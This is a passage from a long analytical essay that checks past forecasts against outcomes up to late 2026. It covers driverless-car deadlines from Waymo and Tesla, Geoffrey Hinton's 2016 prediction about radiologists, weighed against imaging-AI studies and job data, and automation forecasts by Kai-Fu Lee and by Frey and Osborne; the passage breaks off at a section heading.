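Waymo opened its Chandler service in time for all three deadlines. If all three predictions are among Brooks's eighteen, he should count only fifteen misses. Nair's is debatable because nobody can buy a Waymo, and Holman's because he was reporting other people's opinions. Daimler's chairman made a fourth prediction, but he said only that fully autonomous vehicles "could be available" by 2025, and it is hard to see what would have refuted that.

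These three predictions don't specify who will make the cars, how many there will be or where they will run, so Waymo's success can count as fulfilling them. But it doesn't fulfil the predictions that companies made about their own named products, such as BMW's self-driving iNext in 2021, Nissan's autonomous car for city traffic in 2020 or an Audi A8 with "full autonomy" in 2017. Brooks is therefore too harsh in saying that nothing came true, but he is right about the promises that a customer or an investor could have held a company to.

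The list also includes later dates from people who weren't selling cars. Robert Hartwig, who headed an insurance industry institute, said in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads, which means 2028 to 2033. It is too early to judge that prediction, but unlike most of the others, it might turn out right.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had promised, and then promised five more cities for 2026. By October 2026 it was in 15 major American cities, according to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. So Waymo's recent targets have been accurate, but they are for opening a working service in new cities within about a year, whereas the executives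 who set targets in 2015 and 2016 assumed that somebody would first make the technology work.

Waymo's safety record is good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles don't fully describe the current system.

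Waymo's cars have done badly on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as it had in May after similar incidents. It says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

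Human staff still do a lot of work for these cars. Brooks describes three groups at Waymo: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote workers who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He says many people believe the cars need remote advice every few miles, but Waymo doesn't publish the figure. Reimer, too, says of such services that "it is not autonomous driving".

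Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began offering some rides without that monitor in January 2026. By November it was running cars with no employee inside in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. Musk's 2019 prediction has a signed error of +6 years if it is scored only on when Tesla first had robotaxis with no employee inside. The error is still growing if the prediction is scored on when Tesla has a million of them. On 4 December 2026 Tesla had 1,958 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles, and some of those may not have been carrying passengers.

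In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never arrive. Tesla began giving rides in it in Austin that September. Brooks had good reason to distrust Musk's dates, but eleven years of missed deadlines made it easy to assume that Musk would miss the next one too.

### Why the dates were too early

Rare situations caused much of the delay. A car can learn fairly quickly to follow a lane and stop at lights, but then it meets a lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers can't list all such cases in advance. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, made one of the best forecasts of the period. It wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years but only in limited areas, and that validating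 them might take years because they had to encounter so many uncommon situations. Brooks argued in 2021 that the problem was even worse, since "some pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to hold the industry up.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how one unusual event can disrupt a system that usually works. Drivers there are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a confirmation request first, which had been a sensible precaution when the fleet was small. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions until the company suspended the service.

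Executives also saw impressive demonstrations, but even a flawless one is weak evidence that a car is safe. The coast-to-coast drive that Musk kept promising is roughly 2,800 miles. Human drivers in the study that TechSpot describes had 4.06 crashes per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would average 0.11 crashes over that distance, so it would complete the trip without a crash about nine times in ten.

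Proving that a car is safe takes much more driving. If crashes happen at random at a steady rate, a car has to cover about 740,000 miles without crashing before we can be 95% confident that it crashes less often than those human drivers. Serious injuries are rarer, so showing that a car causes fewer of them takes many more miles, and a major change to the software partly restarts the count. In 2017 Musk said that the hard part was getting a car to work more than 99.9% of the time, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. He still expected people to be sleeping at the wheel in about two years.

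Regulation explains only part of why the deadlines were missed. Musk often added a year or more for regulators, and in April 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown". But several of his predictions were about what the car would be able to do, regardless of approval, and those failed too. Tesla didn't need a permit for passenger service to make a Level 5 system work in its own tests. When regulators slowed Waymo down in November 2026, it was because its cars had driven into a construction zone.

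Cost held back companies whose cars more or less worked. Robotaxis are meant to save the cost of a driver, but every remote worker and roadside helper reduces that saving. At the end of 2025 Waymo had annual revenue of about $350 million, after raising $5.6 billion to expand. Uber's chief executive said in 2015 that its fleet would be driverless by 2030, but Uber gave up in December 2020, handing its self-driving division and $400 million in cash to another company.

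### Whether a target is a forecast

Companies stood to gain from announcing early dates. When GM told investors about its planned 2019 launch, Ammann said that a self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with an average of $30,000 for an ordinary one, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Zimmer argued in his essay that the future belonged to Lyft's fleet, not to Tesla's plan for private owners to rent out their cars. Brooks thinks that Musk's predictions raised Tesla's share price, and that the prospect of their car earning money as a taxi persuaded many buyers to pay for the self-driving software in advance.

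But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters who weren't selling cars were also optimistic. In 2016, Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, though it didn't expect all of them to be fully autonomous. In 2015, the US Secretary of Transportation said that driverless cars would be in use all over the world within ten years. It seems likely that many executives believed their dates and had little incentive to look for mistakes.

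Tesla investors sued in California in February 2023, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by making misleading statements about when the cars would drive themselves. The judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", which means vague optimism of the kind companies routinely express. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again. Anyone who regards a forecast such as "next year for sure" as puffery would not use it as evidence of what will happen next year.

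A more sympathetic defence is that targets are meant to motivate people. A manager who wants a team to finish in five years may get more out of it by asking for three, and the target can speed up the work even if the team misses it. Urmson's remark about his son fits this defence well, and Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) presents the boy's licence as Urmson's motivation, not as a schedule. Nobody can say whether Waymo would have opened its service later without that target.

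This defence works only if the people setting the targets don't also present them as forecasts. Musk told investors, whom the targets were not meant to motivate, that he felt "very confident predicting" robotaxis. Urmson kept his target separate from his forecast. In 2016, a year after setting his team's deadline, he told an audience that driverless cars might be three years away or thirty and that the answer was "a bit of both", as quoted in Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*. Waymo opened its small service in Chandler four years after that talk. Ten years after it, most American cities still have no driverless taxis.

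## Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists, 2016

In November 2016, the scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known prediction about AI in medicine. On stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto with Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now" and that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Gans remembers no pushback on stage.

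People who retell the story often leave out what Hinton said next, as quoted in The New Republic: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He also gave the 10-year estimate to a magazine writer, according to a forum post on AuntMinnie, a website for radiologists, so it wasn't a slip. Both deadlines, November 2021 and November 2026, have passed.

According to a paraphrase in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, Hinton's reason was that a deep-learning system "can get a lot more experience" than a human. He gave no calculation, so his prediction was expert intuition.

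He made three claims, and they don't stand or fall together:

1. Deep learning will read medical images better than radiologists.
2. This will happen within five years, or perhaps ten.
3. Hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists.

The first two make up a capability claim. The advice depends on an unstated deployment claim, that hospitals will need far fewer radiologists once software reads the images better.

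| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI beats most radiologists on one broad type of scan by November 2026 | Right, by two months |
| AI beats radiologists across the whole range of scans by November 2021 | Too early |
| AI beats radiologists across the whole range of scans by November 2026 | Too early, but by less than the jobs figures suggest |
| Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Not a prediction, but bad advice |

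### Specialised systems

For years the main obstacle was that most radiology programs looked for only one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, made this point in 2025.

The best evidence for Hinton appeared in the journal Science on 18 September 2026. The Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital of Zhejiang University had built RADAR, a single model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen on CT scans. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 examinations, according to their summary, *RADAR*. The method copies how radiologists work through an abdomen, one organ at a time:

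1. The model separates the scan into organs.
2. It matches each organ with what the hospital's report said about that organ, so nobody has to mark the abnormalities by hand.
3. For a new scan, it compares each organ with descriptions of a condition being present and being absent.
4. It shows the doctor a heat map of the suspicious areas.

RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. The average was only slightly lower at eight outside hospitals, about 0.895, and it was 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

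The researchers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better than 23 of them, including all 15 juniors and eight of the 11 seniors, and the other three seniors did only slightly better than RADAR, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

This is close to what Hinton predicted, but only for one part of the body and one type of scan. The test also involved reading images in isolation. 澎湃新闻 points out that radiologists in a hospital usually also know the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

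Other specialised systems also perform well. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that an AI model for prostate MRI had an AUC of 0.89 on outside data in an international study. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, which learned from nearly a million brain-imaging studies. It beat both general-purpose and specialised medical models at diagnosing abnormalities and writing reports, though this doesn't show that it beats radiologists.

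### The Swedish mammography trial

Comparisons on old scans can make a program look better than it is, because nobody's treatment depends on the answer. A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

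Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

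Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The difference in their number between the groups could easily be chance. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the researchers had decided in advance to count anything below 1.20 as "not worse". So the trial shows that AI support didn't do much harm on this measure, and it probably improved sensitivity somewhat. AI support also cut the mammogram-reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

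MASAI is the strongest study here, but it doesn't test Hinton's claim directly. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial compared two radiologists with software plus one or two radiologists. It supports using AI in screening, but it didn't test what would happen without a radiologist.

### General-purpose models

Anyone can now upload a scan to a chatbot, but until recently the answer was likely to be wrong. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five AI models on 50 hard cases, each with one clear diagnosis. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

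Three months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% and became the first general-purpose model to outscore the trainees, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). The models improved strikingly fast, but the cases were deliberately difficult and only four radiologists took the test, so the scores don't show how models and radiologists compare in routine work.

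In 2026 the same laboratory released a version with 200 cases and 16 models. Confident correct answers earned full points, confident wrong answers lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with the radiologists. The best models therefore trail experts on this test mostly because they are worse at recognizing when they might be wrong, which matters a great deal if nobody checks the answer.

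A different benchmark, *ABRA* (2026), asked models to operate the software radiologists use to view and mark scans. The models could use the tools but mostly couldn't detect the disease. GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 on marking findings correctly when the benchmark supplied them, but 0.03 when the model had to find them itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the ten models at finding them unaided, scored 0.25.

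Specialised models still have an advantage on this kind of work. According to Axis Imaging News, Harrison.ai says its radiology model was the only model it tested that passed the short-case part of the exam that certifies British radiologists. The company was testing its own product, but the result agrees with Hollon's results on brain scans.

By November 2026, AI was better than most radiologists at finding a long list of conditions on abdominal CT, and breast screening was more sensitive when radiologists used it. It was not clearly better than radiologists on difficult cases from across the field, or at recognising its own mistakes. One demanding criterion, from the forum thread about Hinton, was that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, except where the law requires a trained physician. Hinton was wrong by that criterion. If "do better than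 radiologists" means beating most of them at a large part of their reading, his ten-year estimate was roughly right, but his five-year estimate was too short.

### Radiologists' jobs since 2016

The United States had roughly 37,000 radiologists in 2023. Their number has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days.

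The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota grew much faster than the country's, rising 55% from 2016 to 2025, to 400 people, according to Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs the department, says that Hinton's prediction spurred him and his colleagues to set up a team to assess AI tools. The clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. Mayo is only one hospital, but its experience shows that the use of AI and the number of radiologists can grow together.

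The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years. This is a forecast of how many people will be qualified to do the work, so it isn't evidence of whether hospitals will still want them in 2055.

Some of the evidence that people cite against Hinton is irrelevant because it concerns radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than radiologists, who interpret the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. A program that reads images perfectly would not position a patient for an X-ray, and if it led doctors to order more scans, the shortage would get worse.

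Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done damage if hospitals had followed it. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Mousa. At about that rate, each year without new trainees would have meant over a thousand fewer future radiologists in a country that already has too few. Training after medical school takes at least five years, so the gap would have opened in the early 2020s and lasted for years after hospitals resumed training. The radiology trainee who wrote the New Republic article knows people who did choose other careers because of such predictions.

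### A task and a job

Software can take over the task of reading scans without removing the need for radiologists, because their job includes other tasks. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, according to Mousa. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and check whether the right scan was ordered. Some perform procedures such as image-guided surgery.

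In the RADAR study, AI help reduced radiologists' reading time by 30.7%. If reading is a third of the job, that saves about 10% of a radiologist's working time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If all their tasks grew in line with the number of scans, hospitals would need roughly 12% more radiologist time than before (0.90 × 1.25 ≈ 1.12), even though each scan took less work.

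If software did all the reading and needed no checking, two-thirds of radiologists' work would remain. Hospitals would then need about 17% less radiologist time even if the number of scans rose by 25%, and scans would have to rise by 50% to keep everyone busy. Radiologists still have work because reading scans is only part of their job, but that doesn't guarantee they always will.

Making scans cheaper to read may increase the number of scans. Hinton gives this as the first reason his prediction was bad in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He says health care is "elastic", meaning that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper, and that the radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. Americans have also been getting older and more of them have health insurance, so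 the number of scans would probably have risen without AI.

AI doesn't always save radiologists time. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that programs which flag possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which flags are false (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). But one radiologist at Mayo saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a program she helped to develop (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*).

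Rules about payment and blame would slow substitution even if the software were ready:

- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read.
- **Liability.** Nobody is sure who is responsible when a program working alone misses a diagnosis.
- **Insurance.** Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, since a faulty program could harm many patients where a careless doctor harms one at a time.
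- **Approval.** A company that retrains an approved model has to get approval again, according to Mousa.

AI has entered radiology despite these obstacles. American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, and about three-quarters were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The obstacles have mainly kept a physician in charge of the result. They account for only part of the delay, because until RADAR no single program could cover even the abdomen at an expert's level.

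### Hinton's correction

Hinton has revised his prediction several times. In 2023 he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had been off by about a factor of three, which would extend his five-year forecast to fifteen years, ending in 2031.

Hinton gave his fullest correction in the New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

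There is a decent case for accepting this. The reason he gave in 2016, that a program can learn from more examples than any person, applies to reading images and not to comforting patients or planning treatment. He also said that it might take ten years. He expected the programs to improve, and those of 2026 are far better than those of 2016, with no sign that progress has stopped.

But the correction doesn't justify his advice, because his mistake in 2016 was about what radiologists do, not just how he worded the prediction. If Hinton had thought that image analysis was only a third of the work, he would have had no reason to tell hospitals to stop training radiologists, or to compare radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He must have thought that reading images was most of the job. In June 2026 he more or less admitted this to Big Technology.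 He explained that his model of a radiologist was a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job where he only interpreted scans.

"Wrong on timing but not direction" is also a weak defence of a dated prediction, because no delay can prove a forecaster wrong if he may keep moving the date. The New Republic article makes much the same complaint. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases, and he may well be right. But he gave no date for this in June, so this version of his prediction cannot be scored.

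It seems fair to let Hinton narrow his capability claim to image analysis, since his argument was always about that. His advice to stop training radiologists should still be judged as he gave it.

### What others predicted

Langlotz answered Hinton within a year or two by predicting that AI wouldn't replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. The first half has held up so far. There is little evidence for the second half, because in a severe shortage of radiologists, even those who refuse to use AI can find work. Langlotz's forecast can't be scored because he gave no date for either half, but it was a much better guide to the next ten years than Hinton's.

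He argued that humans and machines make different mistakes. In an example he gives in Knowable Magazine, a program finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans and radiologists find 90%. The radiologists will find some of the nodules that the program misses, so its higher rate alone doesn't justify replacing them. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the nodules, so together they could find 99.5%.

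In practice the gain is smaller. Nodules that are hard for a program are often hard for people too, and radiologists don't always know when to overrule the software. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. Doctors who learn with AI may also never acquire the skill to check it. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the hospital that helped build RADAR, says that young doctors write nearly senior-level reports with AI but return to junior level without it. She would have them read each scan before looking at the program's answer.

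Gans and his co-authors also discussed Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines*. They looked at what radiologists do and listed five roles that would remain for humans in the short and medium term. In these roles, humans would, among other things, choose which image to take, interpret the program's output and overrule it when they have information it lacks. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles. This analysis required only a closer look at the job, which anyone could have taken in 2016.

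Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, made a harsher prediction than Hinton in the late 2010s, saying that radiologists still practising in ten years would be killing patients. His deadline falls near the end of this decade, so it is too early to judge, but the evidence so far doesn't support the literal claim. In the RADAR study, radiologists became about 10% more sensitive with the program's help, and in MASAI, radiologists took part in the screening that caught more cancers. A radiologist who reads scans without AI in 2029 may well miss cancers that a colleague with AI would catch, but that would support Langlotz's view more than Khosla's.

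## Forecasts of jobs lost and tasks automated

Hinton's prediction was about one profession, while other forecasters estimated what percentage of all human work machines would take over. The investor Kai-Fu Lee did so twice, in 2017 and 2019. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at AI conferences what share of human tasks AI could do. Andrew Ng made a forecast about how people would search the internet rather than about jobs.

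| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2014 | Half of search queries use speech or images | September 2019 | Cannot be scored |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 and 2017 | 47% of US employment is in jobs that machines could potentially do | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Cannot be scored |
| Survey median, 2018 | AI could do 40% of human tasks | 2023 | Cannot be scored |
| Survey median, 2018 | AI could do 60% of human tasks | 2028 | Pending, with no agreed way to measure it |
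| Lee, 2017 | AI replaces half of human jobs | 2027 | Pending, but almost certainly too early |
| Lee, 2019 | About 40% of the world's jobs are "displaceable" | 2034 | Pending, and plausible only because of that word |

### Kai-Fu Lee's two forecasts

Lee runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures and used to head Google's business in China. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI systems "will probably replace 50% of human jobs", as Fortune (2024) quotes him. That quote has no deadline. The phrase "in the next decade" comes from CNBC's own summary of his views that April, which Slashdot's *VC Founder Predicts AI Will Take 50% Of All Human Jobs* reproduces. But Lee himself gave the same ten-year timeframe on CNBC on 13 November, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*, so it is fair to hold him to 2027.

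His evidence was what companies in his portfolio could already do, such as recognising three million faces at once or paying out a loan in eight seconds. He offered no calculation to get from these feats to half of all jobs, so the forecast is expert intuition.

In January 2019 he gave a lower number and a later date, telling the CBS programme 60 Minutes that automation would "displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world" in 15 years, according to WDEF's *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*. When the interviewer pressed him, he changed this to "displaceable". He also allowed for "15 or 25 years", according to Fox News' *Will robots take over doctors' jobs?*, so the deadline could be as late as 2044. The headline of CBS News' *Venture capitalist* still used the stronger wording, that AI "will displace" the jobs.

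Lee first forecast that half of jobs would be replaced by 2027. Less than two years later, he said 40% would be replaceable by 2034 or later, but he was still defending his first forecast in March 2024.

### Automated, displaced and unemployed

Lee's correction matters because a job that a machine could do, a job that disappears and a person out of work are three different things. Suppose an office employs 100 clerks and buys software that can do half of their work. The office could now handle the same business with 50 clerks, but the service gets cheaper, customers want 40% more of it, and the office needs 70. Twenty clerks retire or leave, and the office doesn't replace them. It lays off ten more, and all but two of those ten find other jobs.

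In this example, software can do 50% of the work, the office has lost 30% of its jobs, and 2% of the clerks are unemployed. A forecast of "half" could be exactly right or wrong by a factor of 25, depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that employers often give workers new tasks when a machine takes over the old ones, and that a growing population buys more goods and services, which creates jobs even while productivity rises. Forecasters who consider only what machines can replace assume that these effects are small.

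### American employment in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report its main findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, below the level expected from its 2005 to 2019 trend.

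Employers are mostly hiring fewer young workers rather than laying them off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. Other figures also suggest that young people are struggling to find work. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 was 9.2% in September 2025, up 2.2 percentage points in a year, according to ThePrint, and young graduates no longer found jobs faster than people who had only finished high school.

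The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic later cut back. April 2023 was also only five months after ChatGPT came out, which seems too soon for it to have changed hiring across the economy. The Burning Glass Institute gave the study a more confident subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". The difference between AI-heavy industries and the rest is some evidence for that, but it is only a few percent.

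Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, Lee's 2017 forecast would be far off. The missing jobs amount to about 1% of American employment, and he predicted 50% by 2027. Total employment has grown by 3.7 million since April 2023. The unemployment rate reached a four-year high of only 4.6% in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026).

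Lee's forecast covered the whole world, and he could reply that he meant jobs replaced, and that new jobs can hide the loss of old ones. But if AI were replacing half of all jobs, tens of millions of Americans would be changing occupation, and even forecasts for the next ten years are lower than that. In *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

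### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, first circulated their study in 2013. Frey and Osborne (2017), in *The future of employment*, used the same method in the journal version. It worked like this:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. They marked each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
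2. They took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database. The ratings covered three things that machines found hard: perception and manipulation (for example finger dexterity), creative intelligence (originality) and social intelligence (negotiation).
3. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 marks from the nine ratings.
4. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability that computers could do it.
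5. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk, and added up how many Americans worked in each group in 2010. The result was 47% at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

When Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of their labels and tested it on the other half, it had an AUC of 0.894, where 0.5 is random guessing. That is a good score, but it measures how well the model predicted the researchers' own opinions. If they were wrong about what computers could do, the model would have repeated their mistake in its predictions for the other 632 occupations.

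"The Future of Employment" (2013) put 47% of US employment in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7, 19% in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3. The expected share of employment that computers could take over is a different figure, calculated by multiplying each occupation's share of employment by its probability and adding the results. Given the published shares, it must be between about 39% (0.47 × 0.7 + 0.19 × 0.3) and 70% (0.47 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3). The 47% also depends on the choice of threshold, and would have been smaller with a threshold of 0.8.

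Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could be automated, not how many people would become unemployed. They wrote that the high-risk jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so their estimate didn't account for new occupations.

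Many people read Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were "at risk" as a forecast of job losses. The think tank ITIF (2022) described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs over 20 years, and then checked whether those jobs had disappeared. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame, because they wrote in the same paper that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated", and that computers were likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) described the 47% as jobs "exposed" to new technology, a milder term than "at risk".

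Estimating unemployment from Frey and Osborne's figure requires another model. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) describes one that tracks which occupations workers can realistically move between. Under their scenario, the model projected that unemployment would rise substantially for about a decade. Many people would compete for a few vacancies in some occupations, while employers in other occupations couldn't fill theirs.

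### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Although nobody can score the 47%, researchers have checked whether jobs that looked risky did worse than others. On the whole they did, but they didn't collapse:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites a re-estimate based on the tasks within each job, which put only 14% of jobs at high risk on average and 10% in the United States. It then followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all of them, by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, according to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*.
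- Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with American employment from 2019 to 2024. Jobs at high or moderate risk did worse than jobs at low risk, but wages rose in every group.
- Wynne and Derr, in *Will AI replace your job?*, asked whether growth in the risky occupations had slowed between 2003–2013 and 2013–2023. They found no correlation with the scores.

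The third result is compatible with the other two because it concerns a different question. If high-risk jobs grew slowly both before and after 2013, the scores would predict weak growth without predicting any change in it. That would mean Frey and Osborne had mostly identified occupations that were already lagging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly found little sign that job losses were speeding up in the occupations that writers on automation often cite.

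One of Frey and Osborne's forecasts has held up poorly. They expected jobs needing creative or social intelligence to be safe for the next decade or two, partly because no chat program could convincingly pass for human. Broady and colleagues point out that language models now write fluent prose and most of the code at some companies, and that people in one 2024 study found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones. Writing, editing and programming jobs, many of which Frey and Osborne rated as fairly safe, are now among those where AI is most useful.

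Employment and wages in the occupations most suited to AI grew overall between 2019 and 2024. These data predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of what happens next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 3.9%, or about 762,000, between 2024 and 2034. Wynne and Derr consider the bureau's projections conservative about AI, but this one would have to be wrong by a very large margin for most office staff to lose their jobs by then.

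### The 2018 survey of tasks

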